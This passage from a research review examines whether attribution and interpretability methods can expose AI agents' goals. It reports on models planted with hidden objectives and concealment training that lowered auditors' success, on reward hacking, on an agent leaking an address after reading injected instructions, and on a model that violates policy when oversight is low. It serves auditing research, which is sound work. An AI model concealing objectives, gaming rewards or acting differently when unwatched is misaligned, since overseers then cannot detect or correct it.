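A language model could also read explanations for a person. Towers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to summarise the predicted rewards, and some of its summaries were wrong. In one Breakout position, the expected reward peaked at 0.27, which meant a 27 per cent chance of breaking a brick. The instructions explained this, but GPT-4o still wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick "with a high level of confidence". For a Ms. Pacman position, it described the rewards as arriving every six or seven steps when it had only the numbers, but listed nine dots over 34 steps, or roughly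 one every four, when it also had the game's rules.

Training a classifier on explanations from agents with known goals, then testing it on new positions, could separate the two causes. If it also scored about 25 per cent on saliency maps, that would suggest the information was missing and that better readers would not help much. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might recognise quirks of a particular network that are unrelated to its goal. Testing it on newly trained agents with the same goals would help rule that out.

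## Do explanations gathered over many decisions reveal more?

In the Ms. Pacman experiment, people had to infer an agent's goal from one explained position at a time. An auditor usually has a log of thousands of decisions, and a persistent goal should affect many of them. If an agent pursues coins, coins should appear in many of the explanations. The strategy summaries that helped people compare Pacman agents already use this idea by picking a few informative moments from many games. Other methods average, select or cluster the explanations themselves.

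### Averaging attributions

The usual SHAP summary gives each feature j its mean absolute attribution over n decisions:

(1/n) Σ |φⱼ(xₖ)|, for k from 1 to n

If a feature raised half of the outputs and lowered the other half, its average attribution could be zero. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this, but the mean then no longer shows direction. A beeswarm plot does show direction, because it draws one dot per decision, positioned by the attribution and coloured by the feature's value. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) summarised the attributions for a classifier that sorts job adverts into IT and other work. The word "software" consistently pushed adverts towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away, while the ambiguous word "development" had almost no effect.

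An average like this can hide a goal that rarely affects behaviour. Suppose an agent runs to the right through platform levels but turns back whenever it sees a red gem. An auditor uses occlusion to explain the agent's moves in 10,000 frames. Half of the frames contain a gap in the ground, and removing the gap lowers the probability of the chosen move by 0.3. Ten others contain a gem, and removing it lowers that probability by 0.9.

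| Feature | Frames | Effect in those frames | Mean over all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Gem | 10 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The gap's average is 167 times the gem's, so the gem's bar would be too small to see on a bar chart. Yet the gem is the only thing here that makes the agent abandon its route. A beeswarm plot would show ten dots far from the rest, which a careful auditor might notice.

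That assumes the ten frames are in the sample. If one frame in 1,000 contains a gem and the auditor explains 1,000 random frames, the chance of missing every gem is 37 per cent. If the levels contain no gems, explaining more frames won't help.

### Choosing which explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure for someone who has time to read only B explanations and wants them to represent the whole model. They call it submodular pick:

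1. Explain every example with LIME, and record the absolute weight Wᵢⱼ of feature j in example i.
2. Give each feature an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).
3. Choose the example whose features have the greatest total importance.
4. Keep adding whichever example contributes the most importance from features not yet shown, until there are B examples.

Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, but this greedy version always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

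This procedure would give the gem more prominence than an average does. With the occlusion scores as weights, the gap's importance is √1,500, or about 39, and the gem's is √9, or 3. The procedure first picks a frame with a gap. Other gap frames then add nothing, so it next picks a frame with a gem. In a real game, there would be dozens of more common features to cover, and the procedure might use up a small budget before it picked a frame with a gem.

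Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on the classifier that separated messages about atheism and Christianity partly by words like "Posting". They compared this classifier with one trained after they had removed many such words. The original was more accurate on held-out messages from the same source (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but much less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3 per cent against 69.0). People without machine learning expertise read six messages with explanations and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They were generally good at this, and considerably better when the procedure had chosen the messages than when they were chosen at random.

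Other participants marked words that the original classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of people's time in total, the new classifiers did much better on the web pages. So explanations gathered over several decisions can help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, at least when readers know enough to tell which words are irrelevant, as these participants did. An auditor looking at an unfamiliar agent may not know which recurring influences on its decisions are inappropriate.

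The sample also needs to contain revealing cases. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including incorrect ones for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Twelve students suggested snow as a possible cause before seeing explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from having longer to think. If all the photographs had been typical, the explanations could still have highlighted snow, but the students would not have seen it cause a mistake.

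### Clustering heat maps

Images are harder to summarise because the same object appears in different places. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. The network's heat maps highlight the wheelhouse in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others, but their average highlights only the centre of the image.

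Their alternative, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, sorts the maps into groups:

1. Make a heat map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting network of links to find groups.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and have a person inspect those.

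The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

The relevance of all the pixels therefore adds up to the output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Its heat maps for horses fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a photographer's source tag, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of images, the classifier's "horse" prediction weakened greatly, and when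 they added one to a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The team already knew about the tags from reading individual heat maps, so that result shows only that clustering can recover a known fault. But clustering also exposed a new problem in a neural network trained on similar photographs. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added to make their photographs square, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

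Later work has automated more of the process. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how well separated the groups are, so a person can start with the most suspicious classes. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools for the whole procedure and uses them to repeat the analysis of the horse classifier.

Examining many explanations may still not reveal a feature that the model rarely relies on. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that a model's explanations can look sensible for inputs that lack the misleading feature, which is a good reason to examine many of them. On handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, SpRAy separated the maps into two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. But Delzer and Bender found that it struggled with complex features and with severe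 imbalance between groups. A goal that acts in only one frame in 1,000 would produce a severe imbalance, so SpRAy could miss it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied game-playing agents. One agent, trained on Atari Pinball, scored far above human level, yet its heat maps never highlighted the flippers during the game. The researchers watched it play and saw it nudging the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. The flippers' absence from the heat maps was a useful clue to this unexpected strategy, but the agent was doing exactly what its reward encouraged, so the absence was not evidence of an unexpected goal.

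For Breakout, they tracked the average relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through six training runs. The tunnel became prominent late in training, which they interpreted as the agent developing a strategy. A trend across thousands of frames is more reliable than a single map, but it has the same problem of interpretation. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways in their own Breakout experiment, the saliency did not reliably move with it.

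### Tracing one action through a long run

Explanations can also be collected from language-model agents, which work through a task by writing text, calling tools such as a booking system, and reading the results. When an agent chooses an action, its input may include dozens of earlier steps from the same run, and an auditor can ask which of them influenced the choice.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the run one step at a time and record how probable the eventual action becomes:

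ψᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i), and the score of step i is gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

In the paper's opening example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund. The agent's memory contained a record of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. If reading that record raised the probability of the refund from 0.01 to 0.5, the record's score would be log 50, or about 3.9.

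The scores of successive steps add up to the total change in log-probability. This resembles a Shapley calculation that uses only one ordering, the order in which the steps happened. If either of two memories alone would have triggered the refund, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit.

Within a high-scoring step, Qian and colleagues then score each sentence by adding two quantities. One is the fall in the action's log-probability when they delete the sentence, and the other is its log-probability given that sentence alone, minus its log-probability given the full context. The full-context term cancels, so the score is simply

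log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | everything except the sentence)

They tested the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seven of which they had designed. In one, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was the user's message that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence was about earning $800 with it. In another, the agent leaked a user's address after reading an email that contained hidden instructions, and the method picked out those instructions.

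Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five chose. The method's top sentence was one of these in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for deletion alone. The result is promising, but the sample is very small. The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because people decided which sentences counted as correct.

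### Larger tests of trajectory attribution

In August 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues published a much larger benchmark in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. It contains 1,351 runs from AgentDojo and Agent3Sigma, which test agents' security against attacks such as instructions hidden in a document. Each run is labelled with the earlier step that was the primary cause of the final behaviour. Language models helped write and check these labels, and the researchers acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

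They tested two simple methods. The incremental method is the step-by-step replay from Qian and colleagues. Leave-one-out deletes steps from the full record one at a time and measures how much the action's log-probability falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled step first.

| Behaviour | Runs scored | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
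| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Ordinary task actions are easier to attribute only with the incremental method. They are the hardest to attribute with leave-one-out, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they are consistently easier. One likely reason for the leave-one-out result is that an agent often restates the user's request in its plan, so deleting the original request changes little.

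Both methods did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled cause 85 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the action and 37 per cent of the time when it came earlier. For ordinary task actions, the figures were 100 and 12 per cent, but the 100 per cent means little because those runs had only two candidate steps.

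Some unsafe runs also have labels for the intermediate steps through which an attack gained influence. Leave-one-out placed only 21 to 29 per cent of these steps among its top three, depending on the source of the runs, compared with 64 to 90 per cent of the steps through which the agent carried out the unsafe action. An auditor using it would therefore learn more about how the agent carried out a harmful action than about what led to it.

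Looking for a single primary cause can also be a mistake. Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels a booking. The airline's policy explains why the agent was allowed to cancel, while the customer's first message explains which booking number it used. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the auditor ask a specific question. Its September 2026 benchmark contains 1,396 questions about which policy was behind an action, where a value such as a booking number came from, how an earlier failure spread, or what caused unsafe behaviour.

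Their method uses small language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters in place of the agent's model:

1. Write an alternative to the action that leaves out whatever the question asks about, such as proceeding without that booking number.
2. Ask a small model to choose between the real action and the alternative, and calculate the gradient of its preference with respect to every earlier word.
3. Increase the weight of words whose meaning is close to the question.
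4. Combine the words' scores into a score for each step.

Three small models rank the steps in this way. If they disagree about the top step, a slightly larger model chooses among their leading candidates. On 1,041 test questions, this system found the labelled source 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models that read the whole record and answered directly. The system did better than Sonnet on questions about policies (86 per cent to 54) but worse on questions about the origin of a value (36 per cent to 68). Its errors on the origin questions usually came from choosing a later mention of the value instead of the step that introduced it.

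The system never runs the agent's model, so it would give the same answer for two agents with different goals if they had produced the same record. Liu and colleagues also found that some small models located the labelled sources better than the agent's own model did, even though they were much worse at reproducing its actions. The benchmark seems to reward finding the relevant text. This is useful for an audit, but it differs from finding out what the agent's network computed. Liu and colleagues describe their traces as the visible basis of an action, not its cause inside the model.

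Qian and colleagues replay the agent's own model, which gives better causal evidence, but still only about one run. The score for the hidden instructions shows that they made the leak more likely in that run. The same score could come from an agent that obeys any instruction it reads or from one with a lasting tendency to share private data. That tendency would be in the network's parameters, which are the same in every run, and no step in the record represents them.

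### A weak test of attribution on agents

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula and colleagues argue that SHAP and similar attribution methods work well for single predictions but can't reliably diagnose failures in an agent's long runs. They propose having a language model read the full record of a run and judge it against a list of rules.

The researchers took 50 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini on simulated airline customer service and used GPT-5 to judge whether each run had violated any of six requirements, such as keeping track of a booking's current state. They then reduced each run to six yes-or-no labels, trained a logistic regression to predict success from those labels, and applied SHAP to the regression.

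SHAP therefore explained the regression, not the agent. It had no access to the agent's inputs, actions or the order of events. With only six labels per run, no method could have shown where in a run something went wrong. A fair test would have explained the probability of a particular tool call given the preceding steps, as Qian and colleagues did. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions describe only what drives the regression's predictions, but they draw a much broader general conclusion. They also don't score the judge's verdicts against known points of failure, so the experiment can't show that the alternative locates failures correctly.

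The regression does illustrate a weakness of averages, which can give opposite relationships nearly the same score. Violations of correct tool use had the third-highest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.415, just behind violations of state tracking at 0.422. But runs that violated state tracking failed more often, while runs that violated correct tool use succeeded more often.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The table of results lists 28 successes and 22 failures, but the violation rates fit 31 and 19. For example, the rates for one requirement are 0.419 among successes and 0.632 among failures, which are 13/31 and 12/19. No whole number of runs out of 28 or 22 gives those rates.

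In the second set of counts, 10 of the 19 failed runs violated state tracking, compared with 6 of the 31 successful ones. This difference is the paper's main finding about why the agent failed. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. Since there were six requirements to test, the result is suggestive at best.

### From a recurring pattern to a goal

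The padding behind the aeroplanes shows what an auditor can gain by aggregating explanations. Aggregation can reveal that a model repeatedly depends on the same feature, even one nobody thought to look for, and it can give the auditor a specific hypothesis to test by editing the input. For an agent, the auditor might find that 900 of 1,000 unrequested refunds trace back to a memory of high ratings, which would be a strong reason to change how the agent uses its memory.

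This pattern would not show that the agent was pursuing high ratings, because it would also appear if the agent repeated whatever its memory recorded as having worked, or treated past refunds as evidence of company policy. An auditor could start to separate these possibilities by giving the agent a memory in which refusing refunds had earned the high ratings. An agent pursuing ratings should then refuse refunds, but so should one that copies past successes, so the test could not distinguish between those two.

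The number of groups doesn't indicate the number of goals either. A Ms. Pacman agent whose goal is to hunt ghosts flees from ordinary ones and chases blue ones. Clustering might well put fleeing and chasing in separate groups, although both serve the same goal. The horse classifier's heat maps formed four groups, but the classifier had no goal in the sense used here.

Combining explanations also cannot provide evidence from situations outside the sample. If two agents have the same explanation for each logged decision, any summary of those explanations will be the same for both. For example, a log of the original CoinRun levels would contain no frame with the coin behind the agent. Another approach is to examine the network's internals, because a feature that is active across many unrelated conversations may be something the model carries from one run to the next.

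## Can attribution inside a language model expose a hidden objective?

One way to test whether a model's internals reveal its goal is to plant a goal and see whether anyone can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave it to other researchers, who knew only that something was wrong with it.

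### A model trained to please reward models

The training had three parts:

1. The team trained the model on machine-written documents about 52 errors, or biases, that reward models supposedly have. One document might explain that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. All the biases were fictional.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

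The model also exploited the five biases that the team had left out of the second step, as well as new ones that it read about only during testing. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model wrote such verses more often as it was trained further on other biases, although nobody had trained it to write them.

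This is good evidence of a general objective, because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly rate them highly. If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, we would not expect it to show the other five. The documents may have contributed directly, since *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can be enough to produce it. But that would not explain why the extra verses became more common later, or why the model exploited biases that were not in the documents.

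The exact objective is less certain. The model might be seeking high scores, or it might do whatever it has read that reward models like. Telling it that developers had corrected the chocolate bias could help distinguish the two, because a model seeking high scores should then leave out the chocolate.

### The blind audit

Four teams investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data.

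The auditors chatted with the model and listed its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its reply as a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models.

Some teams used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The best team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one for reward-model biases. That feature led them to the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

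Marks and colleagues found the documents just as easily when they searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. This weakens the initial impression that the method could extract knowledge the model was hiding.

The features were more useful when the auditor started from a symptom. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the data for similar text only turns up more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe represent reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features helped cause the model to add chocolate.

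All three successful teams found documents that described the whole objective, then got the full list of biases by reading them or by questioning the model about them. Real training data may not contain such documents. Four teams are also too few to show which tools accounted for the successes, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

### Tracing one answer through the network

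Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model with attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a local explanation that traces influence from the words of one prompt, through the network's internal features, to the next word of the answer. The method has five steps:

1. Train a more readable replacement for part of the network. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the replacement imitates the network's layers of neurons with millions of features, few of which are active at once.
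2. Run the prompt. Copy the original network's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and add an error term wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how each active feature affects later features and the output, and remove those that contribute little.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Suppress or activate a group in the original network, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

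For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

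Each graph applies to only one prompt, because the attention patterns and error terms change with the prompt, but the set of features stays the same. So an auditor who finds a suspicious feature in one graph can check whether it is active in thousands of other conversations, which a heat map over the words of a single prompt doesn't allow.

### What the graphs showed about the planted objective

For the model with the hidden objective, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model with 10 million features. Outside conversations, one feature was active almost exclusively on text about the fictional study of reward-model biases. They then wrote 100 short questions and statements and tested each with and without the formatting of a conversation between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100 cases with the formatting and in one without it, a request for a poem, which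 is related to one of the biases.

Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the conversations and in at most 3 per cent of the unformatted texts. The researchers had trained the replacement on the documents about biases but not on any conversations, so it had not learned the connection between the biases and conversations from its own training data.

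A feature that is always active doesn't necessarily affect behaviour, so the researchers made attribution graphs for particular answers, found the bias features in them, and suppressed those features in the model.

| Request | Added behaviour | Did the team train it directly? | Normal rate | Rate with features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | A verse about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
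| A list of law schools | Advice to call the emergency services | No | 42% | 6% |
| A list of law schools | Encouragement to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

After listing law schools, the model nearly always changed the subject to reporting crimes or to voting. Suppressing one group of features almost eliminated both digressions, which suggests that they had a common cause.

When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features active in ordinary recipes, such as those for herbs, pushed the model towards chocolate more strongly, without involving the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had also created a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate whenever food came up. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the answer depended on them despite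 their weak contribution.

An auditor who traced only the soup answer could reasonably have concluded that the model had a bad habit with recipes. The planted objective was clearer in behaviours that the team had not trained directly, because no separate habit was producing them.

### How much does this case establish?

This is the strongest evidence so far that attribution can help expose a persistent objective. The features appeared in explanations of several unrelated answers and were active in every kind of conversation tested. Suppressing them reduced behaviours that the model had never been trained to produce. The tests on the cheese-seeking maze agent also changed a goal-related representation, but that one tracked an object in view. The features here appeared even when the question was about law schools and did not mention reward models.

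However, the researchers already knew the objective, and they could recognise a feature for reward-model biases as important because they knew about the fictional study. The model and its replacement were also both trained on documents about that study, which gave them a ready-made concept to represent. An objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not be described in any document, and it might have no single feature that a person could easily label.

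Suppressing the features also does not show exactly which objective the model has. It would probably have a similar effect whether the model was seeking high scores or copying the behaviour described in the study, because both depend on the same information.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of the mechanism. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one part of the prompt over another. In one example, a user suggested an answer to a difficult calculation, and the model worked backwards to justify it. The graph showed how the model did this, but not why it used the suggestion.

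For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous objective, and that the method would find such an objective a quarter of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

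(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7 per cent. If the method caught 95 per cent of dangerous objectives, the same result would bring the probability down to 0.6 per cent.

Reading the graphs also takes skill and judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that earlier work of this kind relied on people to interpret each feature case by case. Their system automatically groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then uses a language model to describe each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups that helped cause harmful advice in response to a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training. Anthropic has also experimented with using attribution graphs in the safety assessment of a new model.

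### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same kind of objective in Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Their model also exploited the biases they had held out of training, but only when it was trained by comparing good and bad answers. Training it to imitate good answers did not teach it the general objective.

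The new model was better at concealment. Marks and colleagues had found that their model sometimes revealed its biases when they had it write the user's side of the conversation or complete a sentence about "the assistant". These techniques revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples respectively. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment training.

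Examining the model's internal activity was more promising. The team used a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model, so the autoencoder had not been trained on the documents about biases. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the assistant's turn over many prompts and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active at the words where the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places or recommending a film. The same feature was also active on the documents about biases.

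An auditor might not have recognised this feature's importance. In the ordinary model, it responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry, so its usual label would not suggest reward models. The evidence is also only a correlation between the feature's activity and the behaviour. The team did not run a blind audit, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped anyone identify the objective.

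### Attributing bad answers to internal features

OpenAI researchers have used a simpler form of internal attribution that needs no replacement model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, give feature i the score

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the list of activations at one word of the prompt, ā is its average over a large set of prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the activations affect the loss, the negative log-probability of the answer. The formula multiplies a feature's excess activity over the baseline ā by its estimated effect per unit, much as gradient methods do with pixels.

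Suppose a feature is 3 units more active than average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Its score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Returning the feature to its average would lower the answer's log-probability by about 0.6, cutting its probability by about 45 per cent. This estimate can fail where the loss curve is flat, a problem that Integrated Gradients addresses.

A feature's score on a single answer would mostly reflect the topic of the prompt, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing generated a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt and subtracted one score from the other. They averaged these differences over many pairs and selected the 100 features with the largest averages. To test the selection, they raised or lowered each feature in a model and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

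They applied this to two models. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave on other subjects too. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, attribution found more features that could change the bad behaviour than did selecting the features whose activity differed most from a well-behaved model's. This is useful because an auditor often has no well-behaved version for comparison.

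The same feature ranked first for both models, and activating it produced the largest increases of any feature tested, 53 per cent for misalignment and 40 per cent for unwarranted endorsement. The feature is most active on heated political writing, and raising it makes a model's answers provocative and extreme, so it seems to represent a tone rather than an objective. A tone can cause several kinds of bad behaviour without the model pursuing any goal, so a shared internal cause doesn't establish a shared goal.

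The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour first. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) has a similar requirement. The researchers planted three small objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. When they ranked features by how much more active each was on transcripts showing the objective than on ordinary ones, the top features responded to text that named the dessert. An auditor who had not yet seen the model promote the dessert would not know which transcripts to compare.

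### Repeating the audit with AI investigators

Human auditors can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI investigator can start afresh as many times as necessary. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an investigator that could chat with the original model, search its training data and inspect its features identified the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had developed the investigator on the same game, so these rates may be too optimistic for other models.

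Winning required both inspecting features and searching the training data. A later experiment tested whether an investigator could succeed without the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool made from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

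With this tool but no training data, investigators identified the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is better evidence than the original audit that a model's internals can reveal an objective without a document that spells it out, but most attempts still failed. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes mention details that are not in the conversation. The tool is also not an attribution method, because it describes what an activation seems to represent, not how much the activation influenced an answer.

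### Does looking inside beat asking the model?

*AuditBench* compares tools on a wider range of models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are habits, such as flattery, while others are closer to objectives, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. The *AuditBench* announcement reports that, before concealment training, models trained on documents about their behaviour confessed in response to about 51 per cent of prompts asking about it, and models trained on example conversations to about 9 per cent. The stronger type of concealment training cut these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent.

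An AI investigator then had to identify each behaviour, with ten guesses per attempt. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools all had a second language model write many varied prompts:

- Having the model continue plain text, outside any conversation, raised success to 58.0 per cent.
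- Having it write the user's messages raised success to 53.2 per cent.
- Writing the start of its answers for it raised success to 51.6 per cent.

Sparse autoencoders helped little, except in one case where the model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. Chat alone identified this scepticism in one of 16 attempts, and adding the autoencoder raised the number to eight. But starting the model's answers for it worked in 15. Tools that read or alter activations improved the average result on the models that were easiest to audit, but worsened it on those with the stronger concealment training.

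The investigator sometimes failed even with the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. *AuditBench* found that varied questioning beat several methods of looking inside the model, but it did not test attribution, so its results do not show whether questioning would beat that too.

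In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues made the missing comparison, but for decision rules rather than objectives. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. For instance, a model might agree to violate a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule honestly, a third learned to explain it falsely, and a third had no training in explaining it.

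The researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had it write down the rule it inferred. A second language model used this rule to predict further decisions. To question the model that made the decisions, the researchers began its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. Relevance patching, the best attribution method, refines the plain gradient. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

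| Extra information | No trained explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it was honest, but made predictions slightly worse when it was not. Attribution to the facts in the prompt was more useful in the other two cases, by a few percentage points. It was better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering exact thresholds such as 70. With three example decisions, relevance patching improved predictions by about 10 points, but the advantage shrank with more examples. An auditor who can query the model freely may therefore gain little from relevance patching.

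Attribution graphs provided no reliable benefit. This test was less favourable than the one on the hidden-objective model, because GPT-5.1 received the tool's output but could not suppress features to check its guesses. The result still suggests that the earlier success depended heavily on skilled researchers who knew what to look for.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why gradients did better. In one set of models, whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. For the autoencoders and another activation-reading method, the figure was at most about 2 per cent. Scores from these methods mostly reflected which facts were present, whether or not the model used them.

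In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found a similar weakness. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. It did no better with a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

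Attribution is better suited to causal questions, but the questions in *Pando* concern single decisions. For the model that violates the policy when nobody is watching, a good attribution would identify oversight and logging as the deciding facts, even if the model blamed an unauthorised user. That would be an important warning, but it would not reveal what the model was trying to achieve by violating the policy, or whether it would pursue the same goal in a task with no logging to switch off.

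## What tests would establish that an agent has a particular objective?

Several methods use only an agent's behaviour to try to answer questions such as whether that model would pursue the same goal in a task without logging. Local explanations should be judged against these methods, because attributions add nothing to an audit if the auditor can learn just as much by watching what the agent does.

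### Inferring a reward from behaviour

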